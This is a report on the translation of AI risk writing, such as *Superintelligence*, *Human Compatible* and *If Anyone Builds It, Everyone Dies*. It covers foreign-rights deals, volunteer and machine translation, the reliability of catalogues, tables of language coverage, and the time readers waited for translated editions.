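# Which AI Risk Writings Were Translated from English and Which Were Not

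## How AI risk writing reaches readers in other languages

AI risk writing consists of books, posts, papers and reports about catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence and how to prevent it. Most of it appears first in English, and only part of it is ever translated. For each translated text, somebody chose it, somebody gave permission, and somebody either paid a translator or did the work unpaid. Together, these choices shape what people who don't read English can learn about the subject firsthand, even if nobody intended to be selective.

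AI risk writing falls into three groups. Academics, journalists and researchers write trade books, such as *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the general public. Forum writing consists of essays and discussions on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), where researchers and committed amateurs write mostly for one another. Technical papers present research on making AI systems safe. Scientists at universities and AI companies write them for other scientists and usually post them on preprint servers or present them at conferences.

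Many people write about AI risk in more than one format. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, spent years writing forum essays and papers before they wrote a book for a broad audience. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares told forum readers that, unlike much of their earlier work, the book was "being professionally published". Whether a text is professionally published largely determines how it can reach readers in other languages.

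### Selling a book abroad

To publish a book in another language, a publisher needs the foreign rights, meaning permission to publish it in a given language and territory. Either the author's agent or the first publisher holds these rights. Agents interviewed in Jane Friedman's *Literary Agents Discuss Foreign Rights and the International Book Market* say that publishers press for worldwide rights. One agent agrees only if the money is good or the book seems too American to sell abroad.

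Ask UP's *How does translation licensing work?*, a question-and-answer page by university presses, describes the next steps. The interested publisher asks for the manuscript and any reviews, then makes an offer covering the length of the licence, the timetable and the payment. Once both sides have signed, the foreign publisher chooses and hires a translator. The seller usually keeps the right to review the translation. Translators can suggest a book to publishers but cannot buy the rights alone. NYU Press turns down translators who apply without a publisher, and Springer Nature sets the same condition in *The Process*, its guide for applicants.

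The payment is normally an advance against royalties. The publisher pays a sum up front, and the royalties on each copy sold then count towards that sum before the author's side receives anything more, as BISG's *Rights FAQ*, a guide from an American book-trade body, explains. Publishers Weekly's *How Do You Say Deal in Thai* (2006) gives the usual arithmetic:

advance = list price × expected print run × royalty rate × 75%

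The royalty rate is typically 5 to 7 per cent, about half of what the author earns on the original, because the foreign publisher must also pay the translator. For a €20 book with a print run of 3,000 and a 6 per cent royalty, the advance comes to €2,700. The translator's fee for a long book is probably higher than that, so the cost of translation affects the decision more than the cost of the licence. FindLaw's *Licensing Translation Rights II* supports this, noting that royalty rates often rise on later printings, once the first has paid off the translation. Some deals replace royalties with a flat fee, which MIT Press' *Do translation deals include royalties or only a fixed price?* (2025) describes for small print runs and first-time partners.

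The trade press usually announces foreign rights sales in a few lines. Publishers Weekly ran such a notice for *The AGI Chronicles*, an account of the race to build artificial general intelligence by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. The American publisher Farrar, Straus and Giroux bought world English rights at auction from two agents at the agency CAA. Buyers in the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain had also acquired foreign rights.

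"World English" rights cover English-language editions everywhere, and rights for other languages are sold separately. One of the five foreign sales is British and involves no translation, so the sales make at most four translations. The notice lists "Spain" as a territory and doesn't specify whether the Spanish buyer may also sell in Mexico. It doesn't include the foreign publishers' names, any sums or a publication date. A Kirkus Reviews (2026) review posted in July 2026 gave 6 October as the scheduled date for the English edition. The four publishers had committed before anyone could announce a date, presumably based on a proposal, the subject and Roose's name. Publishers in other markets prefer to wait for the English edition before they decide.

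University presses note on Ask UP that libraries around the world already stock English editions, so a translation needs a market beyond scholars, either students on courses or general readers. A popular book about human extinction can find that market, but a monograph on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, would struggle to. For books that do find a market, arranging a translation is routine. Oxford University Press, which published *Superintelligence*, reports more than 1,000 translation deals a year in its *Rights and permissions*.

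The publisher also controls the text. For the Czech edition of *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, an editor at the Prague publisher Argo picked the book for a non-fiction series, secured the rights and then approached a literary translator who had no background in the field. An AI alignment researcher checked her draft only after she had finished it. Argo put prose style first because it reasoned that experts could correct facts later but nobody could fix a badly written book.

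### Routes outside the book trade

Forum writing has no list price or sales territories, and the barrier to translating it is much lower than for a book. Volunteers and enthusiasts with grants translate it outside commercial publishing, which is called community translation. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which ran a programme to pay such translators, explained in *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program* that people can translate web pages independently if the copyright allows, but have to deal with the publisher to translate a book.

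Volunteer translators need both permission and interest, and they can lose interest before finishing. The Alignment Forum's *Translations Into Other Languages*, a list that users maintained until February 2023, includes many unfinished projects. The numbered Spanish series covers essays 1 to 13, 15 and 21, and the French series stops after two essays. One volunteer translated the same opening essay into French, Italian and Spanish. Nearly all the entries are about clear thinking rather than AI, as one would expect if people translate the posts they love.

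A steady team can translate far more. *Altruismo Eficaz*, a Spanish site for writing from effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good), had over 650,000 translated words by the time *Announcing altruismoeficaz.net* appeared. Even so, *Starting a Spanish-language AI safety newsletter* (2026) reported that many foundational texts on AI safety still had no official Spanish translation early that year.

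Online originals also keep changing after translation. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, warns in *Translations of our content* that some of the volunteer translations it lists may be out of date. Two of the Spanish chapters follow a 2017 text.

An institution can also translate its own pages if it has a budget and a reason. MIRI planned between 150,000 and 300,000 words of online material to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Each foreign deal provided a translator for the book but not for the website, so MIRI sought professional translators and second readers in eight languages. It offered to pay them and warned that it might have to drop some languages. Although the website was not for sale, MIRI chose the eight languages because publishers had already bought the book in them.

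With machine translation, nobody has to choose which writings get translated, since a reader can run any English page through a language model. *Translating Everything with LLMs* describes how an enthusiast used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to translate the AI risk essay *Keep the Future Human* into 17 languages for about $45. Friends who read the results called the Polish quite readable, the French accurate but soulless and the Greek too literal. Models have improved a great deal since, so translations made now should be at least this good.

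Machine translation leaves no trace, so its use is hard to measure. In the forum discussion *Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content?*, one participant put 45 per cent on mass translation being a good idea that nobody was pursuing, and 35 per cent on people already doing it without the participant's knowledge. Machine translation also helps only readers who already know that the English text exists, whereas a translated book on display in a Warsaw shop can reach people who have never heard of the subject.

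Technical papers are the least likely to be translated by a person. Nobody sells foreign rights to them, so no foreign publisher pays an advance or hires a translator, and most of their intended readers already work in English. The exceptions are mostly papers that read like essays. Bostrom's website lists Russian and Belarusian versions of his 2002 paper on existential risks, and Azerbaijani and Portuguese versions of a chapter on the ethics of AI that he wrote with Yudkowsky. It lists no translations of "Racing to the Precipice", a game-theory model of competing AI developers.

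### What counts as a translation

A translated edition is a book that a publisher with the rights has issued in another language. Reprints, paperbacks and e-books of the same translation do not count as separate editions. These rules cover most cases, but the rest could change the totals considerably.

Chinese is the most common difficulty in counting translations. Publishers in mainland China print simplified characters, publishers in Taiwan print traditional ones, and agents sell the two sets of rights separately. For instance, Transatlantic Agency's *Announcing the Latest Page Two Rights Sales* (2021) reports the sale of simplified Chinese rights to a business book but doesn't mention traditional Chinese rights. A book that appears in both scripts has two translated editions in one language. Common Craft, whose founder wrote *The Art of Explanation*, counted "6 languages (including 2 versions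 of Chinese)" for that book, which is five languages and six editions under the rule.

Portuguese rights are also divided by territory. *Foreign publishers of my books*, the writer Derek Sivers's list of his contracts, shows one publisher for Brazil and another for Portugal and five African countries, each barred from the other's home market. Two such editions count as two editions in one language. The list also shows two French publishers for a single title, one of them licensed only for French-speaking Africa and Haiti, so the problem arises even in languages with a single written standard. When a source gives only "Chinese" or "Portuguese", as Bostrom does for his later book *Deep Utopia* and 80,000 Hours does for its articles, this report counts the language and leaves the country unspecified.

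The Spanish version of *The Precipice* is harder to classify. A user posted *Spanish Translation of "The Precipice" by Toby Ord (Unofficial)*, dated 6 June 2023 in the EA Forum's *Translation* index, with a link to a file on a shared drive. A reader later asked for another copy because the link no longer worked. People may have read it, but it counts as a community translation and not as a translated edition, because no publisher with the rights issued it and no library had a copy to lend once the file was gone. The Japanese versions of two chapters, which the group EA Japan posted in August 2023, count as partial community translations.

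Even a finished draft does not count as a translation until it is published, because the public cannot read it. Subtitles count as a translation of the video, not of the book the speaker is summarising. An announced edition counts only as a sale of rights until copies are available. Contracts usually set a deadline for publication (18 months in one of Sivers's), but this does not guarantee that the book will appear. *The AGI Chronicles* shows how easily a sale of rights can be mistaken for a published translation. Its German rights have sold and a German online bookshop lists it, but the listing is for the American edition and includes a warning that the item is not in German.

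### What the catalogues show and where they mislead

Publishers' own catalogues are the best evidence that an edition exists, since they usually give an ISBN, a price and often the translator's name. They are less reliable for dates. The Bulgarian publisher's page for Iztok-Zapad's *Superintelligence* credits Maria Kondakova with the translation and gives the date as 11-06-2018, which could mean 11 June in European format or 6 November in American format. Sales copy is even weaker evidence. The French publisher's page for Dunod's *Superintelligence* advertises the book as a bestseller in nineteen languages but doesn't list them, so readers can't check whether the total counts Chinese once or twice.

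National libraries are better for finding first editions, because many countries require publishers to deposit a copy of each new book. A careful library record also separates details that a shop combines. For example, East Carolina University's entry for Yudkowsky and Soares's book has separate lines for the edition, publication year and copyright year. WorldCat, a joint catalogue of libraries in many countries, lets readers search across languages at once, but it depends on what member libraries buy and record, and it often has several entries for one edition.

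Reader-built lists are convenient but warrant the most suspicion. BookWyrm's *Editions of Superintelligence* dates the Oxford hardcover to 5 January 2014, but the book came out on 3 July 2014, as the EA Forum records. Four of BookWyrm's five entries, including the Spanish edition, are dated 5 January of some year, so that day is almost certainly a default used when nobody entered a month.

BookWyrm's only German entry is more misleading because it gives an exact date, 11 April 2016, for the Suhrkamp edition. Suhrkamp first published the translation in late 2014, and the 2016 date belongs to a later printing. Anyone using that date to measure the lag between first publication in English and first publication in another language would get 21 months from the true English date, or 27 from BookWyrm's English date, when the actual lag was a few months.

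Even good sources differ on small details. The Bookseller announced Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 18 September 2025 in both Britain and America, but the book's website gives 16 September for the American edition. Two days hardly matter when lags run to months. The difference in subtitles matters more, because a careless search can count one book as two. The British announcement has "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", and the American title page has "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All".

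Authors' own lists include volunteer translations that no library holds, but authors maintain them unevenly. On his page, Bostrom lists translations for more than a dozen of his papers but none for *Superintelligence*, his best-known book, although it has been translated.

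## Which books were translated, and into which languages

No catalogue lists every edition, so counting translations requires starting from a list of books and looking up each one. The ten books here, all first published in English between 2013 and 2025, deal wholly or partly with catastrophic harm from AI.

Four of the books come from a list of key works in *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS): *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark, and CAIS's own textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Four more are trade books published between *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the writer Brian Christian,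 and *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with Michael Bhaskar. The last two were included because they seemed unlikely to have been translated much. *Our Final Invention* (2013), by the documentary maker James Barrat, came out a year before Bostrom's book, and *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015) is a very long collection of Yudkowsky's forum essays.

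Most of the books on this list did well in English or have a known organisation behind them, so their coverage (the share of a stated list that exists in a given language) should be higher than for AI risk books picked at random.

Only six of the ten books have enough of a record to tabulate. The foreign editions of *The Alignment Problem*, *Rationality* and the CAIS textbook are unchecked. Open Library's record for *Our Final Invention* is for the English edition and doesn't show whether the book was translated. Listing zero translations for any of these four would be a guess, and quite possibly wrong.

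### The editions on record

*Superintelligence* has the fullest translation record, with editions found in eleven languages. *Superintelligence > Editions*, a copy of the list on the book-rating site Goodreads, has ten entries, including Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, Korean, Polish, Spanish and Turkish editions. Open Library, a catalogue that volunteers can edit, adds a German edition. The French and Bulgarian editions are on the websites of their publishers, Dunod and Iztok-Zapad. Masaryk University in Brno has a library record for the Czech edition, Bostrom's *Superinteligence* (2017), and the Taiwanese bookshop Tenlong links its English copy to a version in traditional Chinese characters. Apple Books also lists a *Superintelligens* from 2020, but the table omits it because the word is spelled the same in Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which leaves the edition's language unclear.

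*New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced Turkish, Korean, Japanese and Ukrainian editions. It covered recent releases, so it would not include any earlier translations. The bookseller Bookbot's author page, *Stuart J. Russell*, lists Czech and Italian titles. The page also credits Russell with German books about Heinrich Himmler's castle and Hitler's years as a front-line soldier, which are surely by a namesake. However, the Czech and Italian titles both mention controlling AI, so there is little doubt that they are translations of *Human Compatible*.

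*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the only one of the six books with a recent list of translations from its authors or their organization, MIRI. According to MIRI's mid-2026 newsletter, *Announcing*, the book was on sale in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, and MIRI expected German and Mandarin editions later that year. A press sheet from Planeta, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos*, also confirms the Spanish edition. Russian and Vietnamese publishers had bought the rights by the summer of 2025, but neither edition was among those on sale a year later.

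The table lists the Russian edition as announced only. MIRI's *Пресс-кит* ("Press kit") is a translated web page that gives the book a Russian title and includes biographies of the authors in Russian, but it mentions no Russian publisher, and its cover images show the British and American hardcovers.

Records for the other three books are sparser. BookWyrm's *Editions of Life 3.0* lists French and Swedish editions. *The Precipice > Editions*, another copy from Goodreads, lists nine English editions and one Czech. The bookseller Schweitzer's catalogue page, *The Coming Wave*, lists a German edition of Suleyman's book and another published by Hans Media, whose language it gives only as "Other". The Hans Media edition is almost certainly Korean, because its ISBN starts with 979-11, a prefix for South Korea. The Goodreads copy for *Superintelligence* similarly files the Korean edition under English.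 Filtering Western databases by language will therefore undercount Korean editions.

In the table, "Yes" means that a publisher, library, bookseller, reader catalogue or the author's organisation lists the edition as published. "Announced" means a sale of rights or a stated plan to publish. A dash means only that no edition was found. Chinese and Portuguese each count as one language, regardless of script or country.

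| Language | *Super-intelligence* | *Life 3.0* | *Human Compatible* | *The Precipice* | *The Coming Wave* | *If Anyone Builds It* | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Czech | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | 3 |
| Italian | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | 3 |
| Bulgarian | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| French | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | 2 |
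| German | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Announced | 2 |
| Japanese | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Portuguese | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Spanish | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | 2 |
| Turkish | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | 2 |
| Chinese | Yes | – | – | – | – | Announced | 1 |
| Dutch | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | 1 |
| Polish | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Swedish | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
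| Ukrainian | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | 1 |
| Russian | – | – | – | – | – | Announced | 0 |
| Vietnamese | – | – | – | – | – | Announced | 0 |
| Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | Unchecked | – |
| **Confirmed** | 11 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 29 |
| **Coverage of 17 languages** | 65% | 12% | 35% | 6% | 12% | 41% | 28% |

The coverage of a book is the number of languages with a confirmed edition divided by the number of languages checked. For *Superintelligence*:

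11 ÷ 17 = 0.647, or about 65 per cent

Korean has four of the six books (67 per cent), Czech and Italian have three each, and seven languages have two each. If all four announced editions of *If Anyone Builds It* appear, it will match *Superintelligence* at 65 per cent of the languages.

The table includes only the seventeen languages in which at least one edition or sale was found, which inflates every book's percentage. If the five unchecked languages turned out to have none, *Superintelligence* would fall to 11 out of 22, or 50 per cent. Many of the dashes probably stand for editions that exist but were not found, which would make the percentages too low.

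The 12 per cent figure for *Life 3.0* rests on one reader-built list, BookWyrm, which records two translations. Such lists miss most translations. Open Library, for example, has only four of the twelve languages known for *Superintelligence*. The true number for *Life 3.0* could easily be six, or twenty. The table therefore doesn't show that *Life 3.0* or *The Coming Wave* was translated less widely than *Superintelligence*.

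There is slightly more evidence for the low figure for *The Precipice*. According to the EA Forum post by the book's Czech translator, an organiser in the effective altruism movement was still trying to get it published in Spanish in 2022. The unofficial Spanish version was posted a year later, and people seldom post their own translation of a book that is already on sale in their language. The dash for Spanish was therefore probably correct as of mid-2023. There is no similar evidence for the other dashes in that column.

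### Checking the advertised totals

Dunod claims nineteen languages for *Superintelligence*, and the records above confirm twelve if the Scandinavian edition counts. Japanese and Russian are almost certainly among the other seven, since publishers in both languages buy many books of this kind. The table has only seventeen languages, so if the claim is accurate, at least two of the nineteen are not in it.

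Part of the gap may come from counting versions instead of languages. Huberman Lab's *Will Protocols be available in languages other than English?*, a page about a popular American health manual, lists 28 versions in 25 languages, because Chinese, Portuguese and French have two each. At the same ratio, 19 versions would be about 17 languages.

Dunod may also have counted translations that were under contract but not yet published. Its page is undated, and at least four of the twelve confirmed editions (Brazilian Portuguese, Bulgarian, Turkish and the Scandinavian one) came out in 2018 or later. If Dunod gave its figure of nineteen before then, either that figure includes editions that were still unpublished or the final total is higher.

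One might hope to estimate the true total from the overlap between catalogues. Ecologists do this with animals. They catch some, mark and release them, catch some more, and see how many of the second catch have marks. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number caught both times. Open Library has four languages for *Superintelligence* and the Goodreads copy has six, with Polish, Portuguese and Spanish in both:

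4 × 6 ÷ 3 = 8

Eight is too low, because twelve languages are on record. The method assumes that an edition's presence in one list is unrelated to its presence in the other. That assumption fails for books, because widely read editions tend to appear in both lists and obscure ones in neither. So the catalogues don't rule out Dunod's figure of nineteen, which is believable for a book with twelve confirmed languages.

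Bostrom states on his website that his writings have been translated into more than 30 languages. The lists beside his papers there contain fifteen, including Azerbaijani, Finnish and Slovenian. *Superintelligence* adds Bulgarian, Czech, French, Korean and Turkish, and the Scandinavian edition brings the confirmed total to 21, about two thirds of the number he claims. His figure covers all his writings, so quoting it for *Superintelligence* alone would be a mistake.

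### Where the editions are

No language has recorded translations of all six books. Korean comes closest, with translations from at least three publishers, so the interest goes beyond one editor. It probably helped that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in South Korea in 2016. The Korean translation of *Superintelligence* appeared the next year, and the publisher's text for it, reproduced by the bookshop Librairie Coréenne, opens with the match and the surprise and concern that followed.

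Czech is more surprising. It has about ten million speakers, a sixth as many as Italian, but both languages have three of the six books. Bulgarian has fewer speakers than Czech but has two of the books, the same number as French, German, Japanese and Spanish. Some of this is due to gaps in the records, since German and Japanese almost certainly have more editions than the table lists. But a complete table would still include the Czech and Bulgarian editions, and that many is a lot for languages of that size.

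The table lists only one Dutch edition, a translation of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, so it doesn't yet support the claim, often made, that Dutch is another small language that does well, though the claim may be right.

The five large languages at the bottom of the table have not been checked for editions of AI risk books. Hindi and Bengali have hundreds of millions of speakers between them, and Arabic, Indonesian and Swahili are each the common language of a large region. The best available evidence for these five is indirect and comes from which languages ordinary American non-fiction books are translated into.

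The Minimalists' *Our Books in Foreign Languages* (2019), from two American writers on living with fewer possessions, lists 21 languages, and the health manual's list has 25. Of the seventeen languages in the table, all but Russian appear on at least one of these lists. None of the five large languages appears on either. AI risk books seem to be translated into the same languages as books on decluttering and sleep. If a reader of Hindi finds no translation of *Human Compatible*, the reason probably lies in the book trade generally and is not specific to AI.

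Two books are a small sample, and both are American self-improvement books. A book with a wider subject can be translated into more languages. According to Gapminder's page *Factfulness (the book)*, that bestseller on global development will appear in 36 languages and is already available in Arabic. Bostrom's site also lists an Arabic translation of a paper on human dignity, but nothing in Hindi, Bengali, Indonesian or Swahili. Of these five languages, Arabic is therefore the most likely to have some editions of AI risk writings. A low number is a reasonable guess for the other four, but checking it would require searching catalogues in Delhi, Dhaka, Jakarta and Nairobi.

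Croatian, Greek, Hungarian, Romanian and Slovak are on both lists but have no row in the table, so a search for Dunod's missing languages would start with them.

### Why some languages get more books

Market size, measured by number of speakers, is a poor explanation for which languages got translations. Bengali has more than twenty times as many speakers as Czech. A publisher needs a few thousand people who will pay for a hardback about the future, and costs low enough to make a few thousand copies worthwhile.

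Low pay for translators is a plausible, if unhappy, reason for the good coverage in Czech. In her account on the EA Forum, the Czech translator writes that competition keeps pushing down both book prices and pay, and that literary translators earn very little. Such low fees help to make short print runs affordable. She also counts more than 7,600 publishers for ten million Czech speakers, against about 900 in the United Kingdom, which has nearly seven times the population. That is some 760 publishers per million people against 13, and a gap of that size can't be real. Her Czech figure comes from a trade association's report and the British one from an online business directory, and the two surely define a publisher differently.

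Local publishers' habits explain more of the detail, since editors look for titles to fill their series. Argo published *The Precipice* in Crossover, a series of books that propose solutions to the world's problems. The series also includes *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism, and *Humankind* by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman. Iztok-Zapad published *Superintelligence* in a collection called "Beautiful Mind", and also sells *The Singularity Is Nearer* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The ISBN of the French *Life 3.0* begins with Dunod's prefix, 978-2-10, so Dunod published both French books in the table.

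In a small language, a single editor has a lot of influence over what gets translated. If Argo had not accepted *The Precipice*, Czech coverage would be 33 per cent instead of 50. The effective altruism movement did not arrange the translation. The translator met the Czech group only after she had finished her draft, though one of its members later helped with proofreading.

She also advises local groups on how to pitch such a book, and suggests telling publishers that it "sells well and has been published in other languages". If this persuades publishers, each translation makes the next one easier to sell, and a book with no translations stays untranslated. Books of similar quality would then have very different numbers of translations. Dunod uses the same argument with readers when it cites nineteen languages.

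Books were translated into Dutch, Danish and Swedish even though many speakers of these languages can read the English originals. Dutch is on both comparison lists, Danish and Swedish are on one, and a Dutch publisher bought *If Anyone Builds It* before the English edition was out. People who can read English may still prefer a long book in their own language. MIRI thought Dutch and Bulgarian were likely lower priorities for its supplementary website, but it had no say in whether publishers in those languages wanted the book.

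The one confirmed Swedish edition may not be further evidence against the English explanation, because Tegmark and Bostrom were both born in Sweden. A Swedish publisher might translate a book by a famous Swede that it would leave in English if the author were foreign, and we can't tell from one edition whether that was the reason.

Publishers in India may have less reason to translate, because they can sell the English edition directly to many of the people most likely to buy such a book. That would fit the absence of Hindi and Bengali from the comparison lists. It wouldn't explain the absence of Indonesian, because far fewer Indonesians read English comfortably.

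Publishers bought translation rights to *If Anyone Builds It* in eight languages before its English release. By mid-2026 the Italian, Spanish, Dutch, Korean and Bulgarian translations were on sale, but the Mandarin, Russian and Vietnamese ones were not. This pattern may reflect censorship, since the state licenses or polices what publishers print in China, Russia and Vietnam. If delays fell at random, the chance that these would be the three late translations, given three late translations out of eight, is 1 in 56.

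The censorship explanation is weaker than it sounds, because it was proposed after the pattern was noticed. The German edition was also still to come, and nobody suspects censorship there. The German deal was apparently a later one, but so were the Portuguese and Japanese deals, and those editions were already out. Official approval can also delay a book when nobody objects to its contents. Many Western authors and agents stopped selling rights in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may be why Russian is missing from both comparison lists. All three publishers bought the book, so fear of censorship did not stop them from trying to publish it. The traditional Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* is not evidence about censorship in mainland China, because Beijing does not control Taiwan's publishers.

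The effect of an author's fame is hard to test, because fame leads to translations and translations add to fame. Bostrom is now well enough known that a single paper of his can become a book. Apple Books lists *Die verwundbare Welt* (2021), a German edition of his essay on whether technology makes civilisation fragile. But *Superintelligence* made him famous outside philosophy in the first place. Yudkowsky and Soares were little known to the general public in 2025, yet publishers in eight languages bought their book before any reviews appeared.

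*The Precipice* was translated into one language, according to the records used here, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was translated into at least eleven. Ord and Bostrom were both philosophers at the same Oxford institute, and both wrote serious books about human extinction that did well in English. Bostrom's book came out six years earlier and the list of Ord's editions may be out of date, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of ten languages. More likely, foreign publishers wanted a book about AI, and Ord's was harder to sell because it also covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and volcanoes.

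## How long readers waited for a translation

*Superintelligence* reached Korean and Czech readers in 2017, about three years after the English edition, and Bulgarian readers in 2018. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was on sale in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian about six months after it came out in English. Publishers seem to have become much faster, though how much faster depends on how one measures the wait. The wait for a German edition got longer.

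The lag is the time between a book's first publication anywhere in English and its first publication anywhere in the other language. *Superintelligence* appeared in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States on 1 September, so counting from the American date would shorten each of the book's lags by about two months. A Brazilian edition ends the lag for Portuguese even if shops in Portugal can't sell it. Later printings don't count, so the German lag for *Superintelligence* ends with Suhrkamp's first edition in late 2014.

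### The stages of the lag

A lag has four parts:

lag = (date of rights sale − date of English publication) + translation + editing + wait for a slot

The time from English publication to the sale of translation rights is negative when a foreign publisher buys the book before it comes out in English. Editing includes any check by the author's side or an expert, plus typesetting and proofs. The finished translation then waits for release because publishers plan their lists by season and tell bookshops about them months ahead. A translation that just misses the spring list may wait until autumn.

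The Spanish edition of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It* came out on 4 March 2026, so readers waited 169 days after the English publication on 16 September 2025. Spanish was already one of eight languages with a book deal by 21 July 2025, 57 days before the English publication, when MIRI called for help with the book's online supplement. The publisher therefore had the book for at least 226 days before the Spanish edition came out.

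Translation itself accounts for only a small part of a long delay. At an assumed five pages per working day, a translator would need about eleven weeks for the British paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which has 272 pages according to Schweitzer. The 352 pages of the English *Superintelligence* would take fourteen weeks, or 28 at half the speed, which is reasonable for a dense book by a philosopher. Even 28 weeks is less than seven months, while the Bulgarian edition took almost four years. Most of that time must have passed before translation began, either because no publisher had bought the rights or because the one that had was in no hurry.

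A Suhrkamp edition in late 2014 means a lag of three to six months, which is barely enough time to translate and edit the book. Suhrkamp probably bought the rights or had the manuscript before the English edition appeared.

### Lags for the two earlier books

The Bulgarian date for *Superintelligence*, 11-06-2018, is ambiguous on its own, but the same page settles the question. Iztok-Zapad dates one of its news items 15/09/2025, which only makes sense with the day first. The book therefore came out on 11 June 2018, 47 months after the English edition. (In American format the lag would be 52 months.)

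The dates for other translations of Bostrom's book are less exact. The Korean and Czech editions came out in 2017, between 30 and 42 months after the original. The Brazilian and Turkish editions came out in 2018 or later, at least 42 months after the original. Apple Books sells an edition in one of the Scandinavian languages from 2020, more than five years after the original.

Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in English in October 2019. The Center for Human-Compatible AI dates the Ukrainian edition to 2020, 3 to 15 months later, and the Turkish, Korean and Japanese editions to 2021. Since the centre posted its notice on 4 September 2021, those three came out 15 to 23 months after the English edition. The pandemic disrupted publishing in 2020, so some of that wait may have been unrelated to demand for the book.

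### The release history of *If Anyone Builds It*

MIRI announced the book in May 2025, as it recalled in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). By 21 July, publishers had deals to publish it in Italian, Spanish, Dutch, Korean, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, Russian and Bulgarian. German, Japanese, Portuguese and French were not on the list. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list shortly after release, so any publishers waiting to see how it did in English soon found out.

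The first translations came out in spring 2026. One press sheet from Planeta gives 4 March for the Spanish edition, published by its imprint Ediciones Destino, which makes the lag 169 days. Another gives 24 April, which would make it 220 days. However, MIRI's newsletter of 19 March already listed the Spanish edition as available, so the April date must be for a reprint or another format.

The same newsletter listed the Italian and Bulgarian editions as available, without giving their release dates, so both lags were at most 184 days. It also gave publishers' announced dates for three more editions: 24 March for Dutch, 2 April for Brazilian Portuguese and 22 April for Japanese. Those dates may have slipped, but only by weeks, because all three languages were on MIRI's list of available editions at the end of June. The Dutch bookshop Hoeksteen also stocks Yudkowsky and Soares's *Als iemand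 dit bouwt, gaat iedereen dood*.

In March the Korean edition was neither available nor given a release date, but it was on the June list. The Korean publisher bought the rights before the English release, and apparently before the Japanese publisher did. It still finished after the Japanese publisher or not long before it, so an early contract does not guarantee an early translation.

In June, MIRI still expected German and Mandarin editions before the end of the year. The German one has almost certainly appeared. Linß (2026) reviewed it as a new book for the Catholic news agency KNA on 28 September, in *Maschine gegen Mensch* ("Machine against human"), with a cover picture from the Munich publisher Droemer. The review doesn't include a release date, and reviewers often get copies early, so late September is a good estimate but unconfirmed. Schweitzer expected the British paperback around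 17 September, so the German edition seems to have come out at about the same time, a year after the original.

No Mandarin, Russian or Vietnamese edition had turned up by 5 December 2026, and MIRI's updates from the autumn mention no new translations.

| Language | Deal by July 2025 | First edition | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Yes | 4 March 2026 | 169 |
| Italian | Yes | By 19 March 2026 | 184 at most |
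| Bulgarian | Yes | By 19 March 2026 | 184 at most |
| Dutch | Yes | 24 March 2026 (announced) | 189 |
| Portuguese | Not listed | 2 April 2026 (announced) | 198 |
| Japanese | Not listed | 22 April 2026 (announced) | 218 |
| Korean | Yes | Between 20 March and 30 June 2026 | 185 to 287 |
| German | Not listed | Between July and late September 2026 | 288 to 377 |
| Mandarin | Yes | None found | At least 287, probably over 445 |
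| Russian | Yes | None found | At least 287, probably over 445 |
| Vietnamese | Yes | None found | At least 287, probably over 445 |

The last three rows give two figures. The first, 287 days, runs from the English release to MIRI's June list, which is the last firm evidence that these editions were not out. The second, 445 days, runs to 5 December and is less certain, because a small Vietnamese release in October, for example, could easily have gone unnoticed in English.

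### Counting the editions that are not out yet

The three missing editions have no lag yet, but leaving them out makes the average too short because they are the slow ones. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the wait has a known minimum but no known end. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Dropping those patients would make the disease look deadlier than it is.

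Counting only the editions published by the end of June 2026 considerably understates the average lag. Those seven editions had an average lag of at most 204 days. Including the German edition at 377 days and the three missing editions at 445, as if all three had been published on 5 December, raises the average to 286 days. It rises further with each additional day that they remain unpublished.

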